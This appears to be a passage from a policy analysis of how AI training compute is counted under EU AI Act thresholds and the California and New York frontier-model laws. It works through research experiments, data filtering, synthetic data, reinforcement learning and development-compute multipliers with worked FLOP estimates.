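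These figures leave out failed experiments and preliminary work that never appeared in a paper, and later tests at larger scale. Barnett also had no access to the unpublished innovations of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The actual compute used was therefore higher, perhaps much higher.

The compute used to develop an innovation has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount. Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028 if the trend continued. The median innovation would then use a tenth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and a model may use dozens of innovations.

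Shared research on that scale would be hard to assign. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP on a research programme and then trains four models with the results, at 8 × 10^24 each:

- If the programme counts in full toward every model, each total is 1.2 × 10^25 and all four are over the EU threshold.
- If the company divides it equally, each total is 9 × 10^24 and all four are under.
- If it counts only toward the first model, that one is over and the other three are under.

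Equal division also poses a problem because the company doesn't know at the first release how many models will follow. The first model would be assigned all of the programme's compute, which would put it over the threshold. After the second release, its share would fall to half and its total to exactly 10^25, so it would no longer exceed the threshold.

Companies also build on each other's research. Kimi K2's developers started from DeepSeek-V3's architecture, and Alibaba started from Llama's for its first Qwen models. Barnett found that only 5 of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, and he thinks even that share may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. A rule that counted only a company's own research would miss most of the experiments behind such a model.

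Under the EU exclusion, there is no need to divide the compute among models as long as people carry the lessons from one project to the next. If the Commission read "by humans" literally, it would need a method for allocating compute from research that agents conduct for several models at once, and Annex A.1 doesn't contain one. The general rule would seem to count the full amount toward each model.

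## Does compute spent on choosing and making data count?

A learning-rate experiment gives a developer one number to use in the main run. Work on data can also produce text that the model trains on, and EU rules treat that text differently from what a developer learns from an experiment. The table gives the most likely answer for each kind of data work and, in brackets, how firm that answer is.

| Activity | EU | California and New York |
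|---|---|---|
| Trial runs in which staff compare data mixtures | Out (firm) | Out (moderate) |
| Proxy models that set the mixture automatically | Out (weak) | Out (moderate) |
| Training a classifier to filter documents | Out (moderate) | Out (moderate) |
| Running the classifier over the documents | In (weak) | Out (weak) |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | In (firm) | Out (weak) |
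| Generating a batch that the developer discards entirely | Out (moderate) | Out (moderate) |
| Reinforcement-learning attempts dropped before an update | In (moderate) | In (moderate) |

### Choosing a mixture

Besides training small models on candidate mixtures, Meta tested small datasets for Llama 3 on a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters. It finished the training on 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset, and checked whether the scores improved. One such test takes

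6 × (8 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP

or about 0.005% of the pre-training compute of the largest Llama 3 model. The staff learn whether a source is worth including and the test model goes no further, so the exclusion for human lessons applies.

Other methods let software set the proportions. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues introduced one called DoReMi in 2023:

1. They trained a small reference model on a starting mixture.
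2. They trained a second small model, the proxy, and compared its loss on each source with the reference model's. A large gap meant that the proxy still had something to learn from that source.
3. At each step, the software multiplied each source's weight by a factor that grew with the gap, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1.
4. They averaged the weights over the whole proxy run and used the result as the mixture for the large model.

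Suppose three sources start with equal weights and have gaps of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. If the factor is e raised to the power of the gap, the weights after one step are about 39%, 32% and 29%. DoReMi's small models had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion. Training both small models on as much text as the large one, plus an extra forward pass through the reference model to compare them, takes about 8% of the large model's compute.

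RegMix (2024) uses many tiny proxy models instead of one. It trained 512 models of 1 million parameters, each on a billion tokens of a different data mixture. It then fitted a regression to predict loss from the mixture, used it to search for a better mixture, and trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of that mixture. The 512 models took about 3.1 × 10^18 FLOP, or 2% of the compute for the larger run.

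If nobody studies the domain weights before the main run begins, a literal reading of "by humans" creates the same problem as in an automated hyperparameter sweep. With DoReMi, the provider can also argue that the proxy is exempt because the European Commission lets providers leave out the training of "auxiliary model(s)", and the proxy exists only to help train another model. But the Commission's examples are reward models and value functions, which score a model's behaviour while that model is being trained. If the term covered any small model trained in advance, it would exclude nearly every automated experiment, and the limit to lessons learned by humans would have little effect.

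In the expert study for the Commission, Erben and colleagues would exclude both methods for a different reason: the mixture doesn't depend on the state of the final model, and a developer could reuse it. That reason doesn't apply if software adjusts the mixture according to the main model's current performance, but these adjustments usually take little compute. Testing the model on a million tokens from each of 20 sources every 1,000 steps adds less than 0.2% to the compute of a run that processes 4 million tokens per step.

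### Filtering documents

A filter chooses individual documents. To build its FineWeb-Edu dataset in 2024, Hugging Face had a large Llama model grade about 460,000 web pages for educational value. It then trained a classifier of roughly 110 million parameters to predict those grades and ran it over 15 trillion tokens of web text. It kept the documents that scored above a cut-off, which totalled about 1.3 trillion tokens.

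Scoring text takes only forward passes, or about two operations per parameter and token. Even if the classifier had read every token, it would have used

2 × (1.1 × 10^8) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP

which is under 2% of SmolLM3's final run. A bigger filter changes the picture. A language model with 8 billion parameters would take 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP to read the same text, more than SmolLM3's entire final run.

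The Commission's Guidelines don't mention filtering. The exclusion for auxiliary models plausibly covers training the classifier, but not running it to score documents. The general rule covers that scoring because better data makes the model more capable. No exclusion clearly applies, since the scoring isn't diagnostic and it improves the model through the text it selects. If the scoring counts, all of it should count, including the scoring of the 91% of tokens that Hugging Face's filter rejected, because the developer had to score those documents to find the ones it kept.

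Several points cast doubt on this reading. Recital 111 of the AI Act names synthetic data generation but not data selection, and the Commission's detailed rule on discarded data covers only model-generated text. Erben and colleagues list data preprocessing among the activities a provider would typically leave out of the count. Developers can also use one filtered dataset for many models, and a company that downloads such a dataset has little idea how much compute went into it.

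Ignoring a large filtering run that a provider does for its own model would be odd, though. Suppose the provider uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for training and filters its data by having a model with 30 billion active parameters read 30 trillion tokens of candidate text. The filtering takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.08 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. That provider should ask the AI Office before leaving the filtering out of its total.

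### Generating a hundred samples to keep ten

The Guidelines are much clearer about synthetic data. In paragraph 120, the European Commission gives the example of a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The provider must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it was "necessary to create the selected 10". This rule applies to synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible.

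Suppose the generating model has 100 billion active parameters and each sample is a solution of 1,000 tokens:

- One token takes 2 × (100 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^11 FLOP.
- One solution takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP.
- All 100 solutions take 2 × 10^16 FLOP, and the 10 that the developer keeps account for 2 × 10^15 of that.

Over 10 million problems, the full amount is 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer keeps 100 billion tokens, and training another model of 100 billion parameters on them once takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Making the data therefore takes more than three times as much compute as learning from it. In general,

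generation ÷ training = G ÷ (3 × y × P)

where G is the number of active parameters in the generator, P the number in the model being trained and y the yield, meaning the share of generated tokens that the developer keeps. If the two models are the same size, generation takes more compute than training whenever the yield is below a third.

Erben and colleagues objected to counting this compute partly because the share of generated data that developers keep varies so much. A developer might keep the best of 10 answers or the best of 100, so two identical training samples could take very different amounts of compute to produce. This is a problem for a rule that assigns a fixed amount of compute to each sample, but less so for the Commission's rule, which counts the compute the developer used for the whole selection. Stricter selection should also produce better data, although the extra compute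 may bring only a small gain.

The objection is stronger when a provider buys the data. In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office recognised that the buyer may not know the rejection rate, and proposed to accept reasonable, documented estimates. The final rule covers any private synthetic data the model trains on, whoever generated it. If a provider buys 100 billion tokens from a generator with 100 billion active parameters, generating the data took 4 × 10^22 FLOP if 50% of the generated tokens were kept, and 4 × 10^23 if 5% were. The Commission's 30% error margin is of little help with a tenfold uncertainty, unless the synthetic data accounts for a small part of the total compute.

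The provider also can't look up the rate in the summary of training content that EU law requires developers to publish. According to the checklist in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the questions about synthetic data cover whether the provider created any, its modality and the models that generated it, but not how many samples the developer rejected.

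Paragraph 120 also doesn't address the compute used to select the best 10 samples. It mentions only the passes that generate the data. Developers often use another model to make the selection, and if that model is as large as the generator and reads every solution once, it uses about as much compute as the generator did. The Commission's reasoning applies to this compute too, because the developer couldn't have found the 10 samples without it. The general rule also covers it.

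### When does a low yield become a failure?

Two paragraphs later, the Commission lets providers leave out compute spent on synthetic data experiments "that fail and whose results are discarded". The two rules are easy to reconcile in clear cases. If a developer generates 100 samples, the compute for all 100 counts if it keeps 10 of them, and none counts if it finds them all useless and deletes them.

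The difficulty is that training on even a small part of a generated batch can make the compute for the whole batch count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and another 3 × 10^24 to generate a batch of text, of which only 1% is good enough to use. If it trains on that 1%, the whole batch counts and the total is 1.1 × 10^25. If it discards the 1%, the batch looks like a failed experiment and the total falls to 8 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. A developer near the threshold could therefore stay under it by deleting usable data.

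This result is less arbitrary than it looks, because in the second case the batch added nothing to the model except what people learnt from it. But it makes the total depend on how a batch is defined. Say a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate solutions to a large set of mathematics problems, split equally among the problems. For 60% of the problems, no solution is correct. If each problem is its own experiment, those attempts failed and only 2 × 10^24 FLOP count. If the whole set is one batch, all 5 × 10^24 count. With 7 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the total is 9 × 10^24 on the first view and 1.2 × 10^25 on the second.

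The second view is better. The developer had to try every problem because it couldn't tell in advance which ones would produce a correct solution, and the Commission counts rejected samples for the same reason. The attempts at problems that went unsolved also weren't experiments in any ordinary sense, since nobody was testing a way of generating data.

A workable test is whether any output of the same procedure went into training, where a procedure is one combination of generator, instructions and selection rule. A developer might try a prompt on 10,000 problems, find the answers repetitive, rewrite the prompt and start again. If the developer deletes the first attempt's output, that attempt is a failed experiment, even though the second succeeds. If the developer adds the few good answers from it to the final dataset, the first attempt counts as well. The Commission hasn't adopted this test,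 but it follows the two conditions in the exclusion and makes it harder for developers to split a batch after seeing the results.

The developer might also drop a generated dataset only after training a small model on it and finding that the scores fall. Both the generation and the trial run then fit the exclusion. But a bad answer can still be training data, because in preference training a model learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse.

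Publishing the data is another way to lower the total. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may look like any other public text. That reason applies to a provider that collects the text from the web, but not to the company that generated it and knows what it made. The exclusion has no exception for a provider's own data, so on a literal reading, the developer in the mathematics example could publish its dataset and subtract all 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Guidelines don't specify when it would have to publish the dataset, or whether it would also have to publish the rejected solutions.

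### Attempts dropped in reinforcement learning

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, a grader scores them, and the software compares each score with the group's average before updating the weights. When a group has both right and wrong attempts, the wrong ones are useful because the update makes them less likely. But if the attempts are all right or all wrong, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from them. Some developers drop such groups and try more problems until they have enough mixed ones. ByteDance researchers built this step into a method called DAPO in 2025.

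This can waste a lot of attempts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is

0.95^16 ≈ 0.44

so the developer drops 44% of the groups for problems of that difficulty. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. For every group that the developer uses, the compute is:

| Part of the work | FLOP |
|---|---|
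| Updating the weights on the 16 attempts | 9.6 × 10^16 |
| Generating those attempts | 3.2 × 10^16 |
| Generating the groups dropped along the way | 2.5 × 10^16 |

The dropped groups make up about 16% of the total.

The dropped groups probably count under the EU rules. The attempts are private text that a model generated for training, and the developer had to generate the dropped groups to find the useful ones. Dropping groups is a routine part of one procedure and people learn nothing from it, which weakens any comparison a provider could make to a batch with no usable samples. The expert study supports leaving the dropped groups out. Erben and colleagues count generation that depends on the model's current state, as in AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, but would let providers exclude computation whose outputs never feed into an update of the released model.

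Reward models raise a similar question to models that judge synthetic data. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model. It doesn't mention the compute used to run one, but the general rule covers it. Erben and colleagues would also count running a frozen preference model but not training it.

Developers now also generate the tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the example of Kimi K2, whose developers used models to write practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking criteria. The model being trained reads the task descriptions, so those are fairly clearly synthetic data. It may never be shown the marking criteria, which affect it only through the grader's scores. The general rule would count the compute used to generate both.

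### The American statutes

Neither the California Legislature's SB 53 nor the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions synthetic data or filtering. Both define a foundation model as one "trained on a broad data set", which suggests that the developer prepares the data first and then trains on it. Generating text also doesn't adjust any weights, whereas every activity the laws list does. One could still argue that generating text for the original training run is computing "for" that run.

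Reinforcement learning is on that list. The compute used for it naturally includes the model's attempts, since the method can't work without them, and the wording doesn't distinguish attempts the developer uses from those it drops.

As a result, whether the same work counts can depend on when it happens. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 2 × 10^25 to have the model write and select solutions to hard problems. If it generates the solutions in a separate job and then fine-tunes on the best ones, the generation probably doesn't count, and the total is little more than 9 × 10^25. If the model writes them during reinforcement learning, the total is at least 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. In the EU, the generation would count in both cases.

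### How large the amounts are

The best-known estimate for synthetic data concerns phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in December 2024. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that generating its synthetic data with the larger model GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. By the usual formula, pre-training phi-4 on roughly 10 trillion tokens took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so generating the data took about 2.1 × 10^23. The total is about a tenth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so counting the data did not change phi-4's legal status. At the same ratio, counting the data would push any model with between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP of pre-training over the threshold.

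Epoch considers phi-4 a relatively extreme case because Microsoft used an unusually large share of synthetic data. The model is also two years old, so it is a poor guide to current practice. Epoch's estimates of training compute leave out synthetic data generation, so they can't show how the share has changed since.

There is better evidence that reinforcement learning has grown. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Erben and colleagues report that by early 2025, DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. Epoch found that compute for reasoning training was then growing about tenfold every three to five months. That pace couldn't last once reasoning training rivalled pre-training, but even with slower growth, how dropped attempts are treated matters more than it did when the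 Commission wrote its rule.

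## How much compute lies outside the final run?

The more compute the counting rules leave out, the more they matter. Developers hardly ever publish the excluded amount in FLOP. Open projects usually report chip-hours, energy or carbon emissions, and companies report money, so most figures need converting to FLOP before anyone can compare them with a threshold. A convenient common measure is a multiplier, the whole project's compute divided by the final run's compute.

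### SmolLM3's chip-hours

Hugging Face published this breakdown for SmolLM3:

| Work | Chips | Days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Ablations for pre-training | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Ablations for mid-training | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384 and 192 | 3 and 4 | 46,080 |
| Total | | | 437,760 |

Mid-training is a late phase in which developers switch to more carefully chosen data. The two rows of ablations add up to 115,200 chip-hours, and the total is 1.58 times the main run. The table covers only pre-training in the broad sense and leaves out post-training, the experiments behind it and any generation of synthetic data.

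The multiplier depends on how the main run is defined. Hugging Face allows 30 days for this run, including downtime, but the completed run took 24 days, or about 221,000 chip-hours. Adding the other 161,280 chip-hours gives a total 1.73 times as large, compared with a lower multiplier if the full 30 days are counted. Hugging Face also lists the pre-training ablations as 20 days in its text but 15 in its table. Using 20 days would add 23,040 chip-hours.

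For SmolLM3, one can also convert the hours into operations. The team's standard test model, with 1 billion parameters, processed 42,000 tokens per second on each chip:

6 × (1 × 10^9) × 42,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second

This is about 25% of the chip's peak speed, and the completed main run averaged almost exactly the same over its 24 days. So while a standard test was running, it used the chips as efficiently as the final run did. Any loss of efficiency would have come mainly from idle time between tests, which the table includes because it multiplies chips by days. If the chips were always busy, the ablations took about 10^23 FLOP, half as much as the final run, and the multiplier in operations is also 1.73. If the chips sat idle for half the time outside the main run, the multiplier falls to about 1.36.

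A hundred standard tests would have used only a quarter of the ablation hours. Tests at SmolLM3's full size probably account for much of the rest, since each takes about 2,000 chip-hours at that speed.

### Totals from other open projects

An older example is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters from 2022. Its developers estimated in *BLOOM* (2022) that the final run caused about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing, which implies that the project used about 2.7 times the final run's compute. Intermediate training runs and evaluation caused most of the rest of the emissions. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the preliminary experiments included training smaller BLOOM models. The multiple would be lower if those were treated as separate products. The developers of OPT, a similar model from Meta, put their total at roughly twice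 the final run.

*LLaMA* (2023) estimates that developing Meta's first Llama models took about 2,048 chips for five months, or 2,638 megawatt-hours. This estimate is harder to use because a figure based on chips and months doesn't separate experiments from final runs or idle time.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models, data and code, has kept the most detailed records. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers its OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers logged the power drawn by one server's chips several times a second during each run and scaled the result up to all the servers in use. The institute made 813 development runs, which took 680,000 chip-hours and 459 MWh. The full training runs took 913 MWh, so development and training together used 1.5 times as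 much energy as the full training runs alone.

That figure depends on which models count as development and on the unit of measurement. Six of the fully trained models were internal experiments that the institute never released. They used about 84 MWh, and counting them as development raises the multiplier to 1.66. Development accounted for 41% of the project's 1.65 million chip-hours but 33% of its energy. The chips apparently drew less power per hour in experiments than in full runs, which suggests that they were doing less work.

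The institute's next generation, Olmo 3, has a much larger multiplier. It consists of two base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each released in an instruction-following version and a reasoning version. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, reported the chip-hours for each stage:

| Stage | Final runs | Development | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
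| Pre-training | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 91.8% |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% |

Total compute is 5.6 times that of the final runs. Experiments on mid-training and data mixtures alone took more chip-hours than all the final runs. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase since the previous generation to the number of stages, each of which has its own settings and data to test. The final runs after pre-training are also short, so even a modest series of trials uses more compute than they do.

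The final column includes one comparison that would normally be classed as development. The team fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model at two learning rates, using about 9,000 chip-hours for each run. It then merged the two resulting models instead of choosing one, so both runs contributed to the released model's weights.

Development's share of compute grew between the two generations, but by less than it appears. In the newer study, Morrison and colleagues say that it rose to 82% of total compute from about 50%. In the older study, however, development used half as much energy as *training*, or a third of the total. The most comparable figures are probably the chip-hour shares for work centred on pre-training, which rose from 41% to 68.5%. Part of that rise may be because the earlier project spread its experiments over seven released models, while Olmo 3 has only two pre-training runs.

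The 82% leaves out synthetic data, which the institute generated on a different supercomputer with AMD chips. This took another 4.9 million chip-hours, which Morrison and colleagues list separately because an hour on those chips isn't comparable with an hour on an H100. As a rough comparison, generating and filtering the data produced an estimated 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from the final runs. EU rules would count the compute used to generate this data if it were private.

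Olmo 3 also shows how far chip-hours can stray from operations. The 32-billion-parameter model processed 6 trillion tokens in 1.05 million chip-hours of pre-training, a utilisation of about 31%. In reinforcement learning, one group of chips generates the attempts and another updates the weights. For the larger reasoning model, the second group processed about 18.7 billion tokens in 27,400 chip-hours:

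6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18.7 × 10^9) ≈ 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP

This is under 4% of what the chips could have done in that time. They spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for the first group to finish generating attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

If reinforcement learning contributes a negligible number of operations, the multiplier for the remaining stages is 5.1 in chip-hours. If the other experiments also ran at half the utilisation of the final runs, the multiplier drops to 3.0 in operations. Lower utilisation in research would narrow the gap between development and final runs when measured in operations, because each hour of development would contain fewer of them. Morrison and colleagues suggest that it would widen the gap.

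### DeepSeek-V3's narrow total

Most developers publish a compute figure only for the final run, if they publish one at all. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gave 2.788 million chip-hours for pre-training, extending the model to longer documents, and post-training combined. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that came to about $5.6 million.

DeepSeek explained that the amount covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure is therefore a fair estimate of what the final run would cost to rent, but a poor guide to what the model cost to develop. An outsider can check the 2.788 million chip-hours against the model's published size and the 14.8 trillion tokens it trained on, but has no comparable way to estimate how many experiments preceded the final run.

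### What three companies spent

Financial disclosures offer a way around this problem. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used them to compare what three companies paid for research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models:

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
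|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The analysis went as follows:

1. Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models released in a period one quarter later, because a company pays for R&D months before the release. MiniMax's spending up to September 2025, for example, went with its models from calendar year 2025.
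2. They estimated the FLOP in each final run, including post-training. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the shared training once.
3. They converted operations into chip-hours with an assumed utilisation, then multiplied by a rental price.
4. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

For instance, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 25% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million.

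The ranges in the last two steps are wide. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation between 15% and 35% and a price between $1.50 and $3.00. Even if the number of operations is known exactly, these ranges make the 90th-percentile cost of a run about three times the 10th-percentile cost. The errors don't average out across a company's models, because each of the 50,000 calculations applied the same utilisation and price to every model. For reinforcement learning, the utilisation range is 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range makes final runs more expensive and so increases their share.

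The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the research behind them in MiniMax's total spending.

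Z.ai's figure, by contrast, probably overstates the final runs' share. Its disclosed R&D compute spending covers fees to outside providers but not the hardware it owns. If the company also used its own machines for research, the true total is higher.

Even the total for OpenAI is partly an assumption. Epoch AI, which published all three estimates, started from press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which doubled research spending to $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, total R&D spending would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would fall to 8%. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024.

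The most expensive of OpenAI's final runs was probably GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated its cost by assuming the run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at the same rental prices as above. The run cost $130 million if all three inputs are at the low end, and nearly $1.2 billion, or 24% of R&D spending by itself, if all three are at the high end. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range shows that the central figure of 9.6% is much less precise than it looks. The main conclusion still holds, since even the high figure is well under half of the spending.

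### From dollars to operations

A share of 9.6% means that OpenAI spent about 10 times as much on R&D compute as on final runs. The ratio of operations performed was probably lower, because a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy fewer operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to achieve lower utilisation than final runs. Jobs fail, engineers stop to debug them and chips wait for the next test, whereas a company works hard to keep its chips busy during a large final run.

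Let *s* be the final runs' share of spending and *r* the utilisation of all other work divided by that of the final runs. If both kinds of work use the same chips at the same price, the multiplier in operations is

1 + r × (1 − s) / s

For OpenAI, with other work at half the utilisation of the final runs, that gives

1 + 0.5 × 0.904 / 0.096 ≈ 5.7

The same calculation for all three companies, with one less favourable assumption added:

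| Company | Multiplier in money | In operations, at half the utilisation | In operations, at a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10.4 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Z.ai | 8.1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| MiniMax | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Nobody has published the real value of *r* for these companies. In open projects, efficiency varied by type of work. Hugging Face's standard tests ran as efficiently as its main run, but the chips that updated Olmo 3's weights in reinforcement learning ran at only about an eighth of the pre-training rate. The estimate for a company that runs its experiments on older, cheaper chips would also need a correction for price.

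Even the corrected numbers are company averages and don't apply to any particular model. R&D spending pays for basic research, models the company never releases and early work on later generations, so assigning all of it to the current models overstates what went into them. If 40% of OpenAI's other spending had nothing to do with the models in the study, the multiplier would fall from 5.7 to 3.8.

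The multiplier also depends on which model the shared compute is assigned to. Olmo 3's experiments served four released models. Counting all the experiments toward the larger reasoning model gives a multiplier of 6.6 in chip-hours. Counting them all toward the smaller reasoning model, which needed far less final training, gives 28. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but using them together counts the same experiments twice.

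Timing also distorts the estimate when a company is growing quickly. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If spending also triples in a year, it rises by about a third each quarter. If Denain and Wu had allowed two quarters between spending and release instead of one, they would have divided the cost of the same final runs by a smaller R&D budget, and the runs' share of OpenAI's budget would have been about 12.6%.

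The multiplier may also differ between leaders and followers. A company at the frontier has to find out which ideas work. One further behind can learn from published research, train on the leaders' outputs or copy what has succeeded, so it should need fewer experiments for each final run. The higher share that MiniMax devotes to final runs fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, since it is close to OpenAI's even though Z.ai spends far less. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

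### What the 2026 filings add

Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. The figures reported from these listings so far are much larger than those in the three-company study, but they either split compute into different categories or don't split it at all.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's prospectus, made public in October 2026, put its compute costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $18.8 billion over the first nine months of the year, and notes that this total includes more than the cost of serving customers. Neither figure separates spending on final runs from spending on experiments.

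Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, which is running finished models for users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI, after devoting the larger share to R&D in 2024. A multiplier based on a company's entire compute bill would therefore count a great deal of inference as development, and the error would grow as the company gained customers.

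Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) gives the second-quarter capital spending reported by SpaceX, which now develops AI models as well as rockets. That money pays for infrastructure that will run many jobs over several years, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Dividing the amount by the cost of a training run would therefore give almost no indication of how much SpaceX experiments.

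## Which legal results would change if it all counted?

Counting all development compute would have the same effect as lowering the threshold. If a project's total is *m* times its final run, the model passes a threshold *T* when its final run passes *T* ÷ *m*. With SmolLM3's multiplier of 1.58, the EU line of 10^25 FLOP is reached by a final run of

10^25 ÷ 1.58 ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The table does the same for an addition of 20%, which is about what Marin's abandoned cooldown or phi-4's synthetic data would add. It also does so for multipliers of 4 and 10, which roughly span the company estimates.

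| Multiplier | Final run that reaches 10^25 | Final run that reaches 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| 1.58 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^25 |

At a multiplier of 10, the American laws would start to apply to final runs of the size that the EU threshold covers now. The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 would still cover the same runs, because the Commission uses the narrow count there.

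The laws cover the largest models whether or not experiments, aborted runs and ablations count. Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of when it last updated its key figures, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American one, even without experiments. Counting the extra compute would matter most for models just below a threshold.

For a company at the frontier, a broader count would mostly make the law apply sooner. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a company's largest run would cross a legal threshold three months earlier if the broader count multiplied its compute by 1.58, ten months earlier if it multiplied it by 4, and 17 months earlier if it multiplied it by 10. Without the broader count, a company that keeps training models of the same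 size might never cross the threshold.

### Models just below the EU line

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is very close. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pre-training tokens, so the usual formula yields

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The smaller V4-Flash comes to about 2.5 × 10^24. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74 × 10^24 for the larger version of a Swiss open model. The other figures below come from Epoch AI, DeepSeek's own total for V3 as quoted in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), and the published sizes and token counts of Marin and Olmo 3.

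| Model | Final run (FLOP) | Multiplier needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 (pre-training only) | 1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.27 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 (pre-training only) | 4.0 |
| Marin 32B | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.2 × 10^24 (pre-training only) | 8.7 |

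V4-Pro may cross the threshold even if experiments don't count, because post-training does and the model is only 3 × 10^23 FLOP short. In post-training, DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate the specialists' predictions. The Commission lets providers leave out the training of parent models used in distillation, and this exemption probably covers the specialists. A rule that counted everything would include their training, along with the steps DeepSeek lost when it rolled the run back after jumps in the loss. V4-Pro's legal class could therefore depend on the counting rule even if its early experiments used very little compute.

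Apertus would need 48% more compute to cross the line. Its main run used about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures, downtime and slow early stretches. Its developers think 90 days on 4,096 chips, or about 8.8 million chip-hours, would be realistic for the same training with overheads. Scaling the total by that ratio gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the line, but this is too high because the chips would be idle for many of the extra hours. Apertus would therefore need a substantial amount of experimental work to cross the line.

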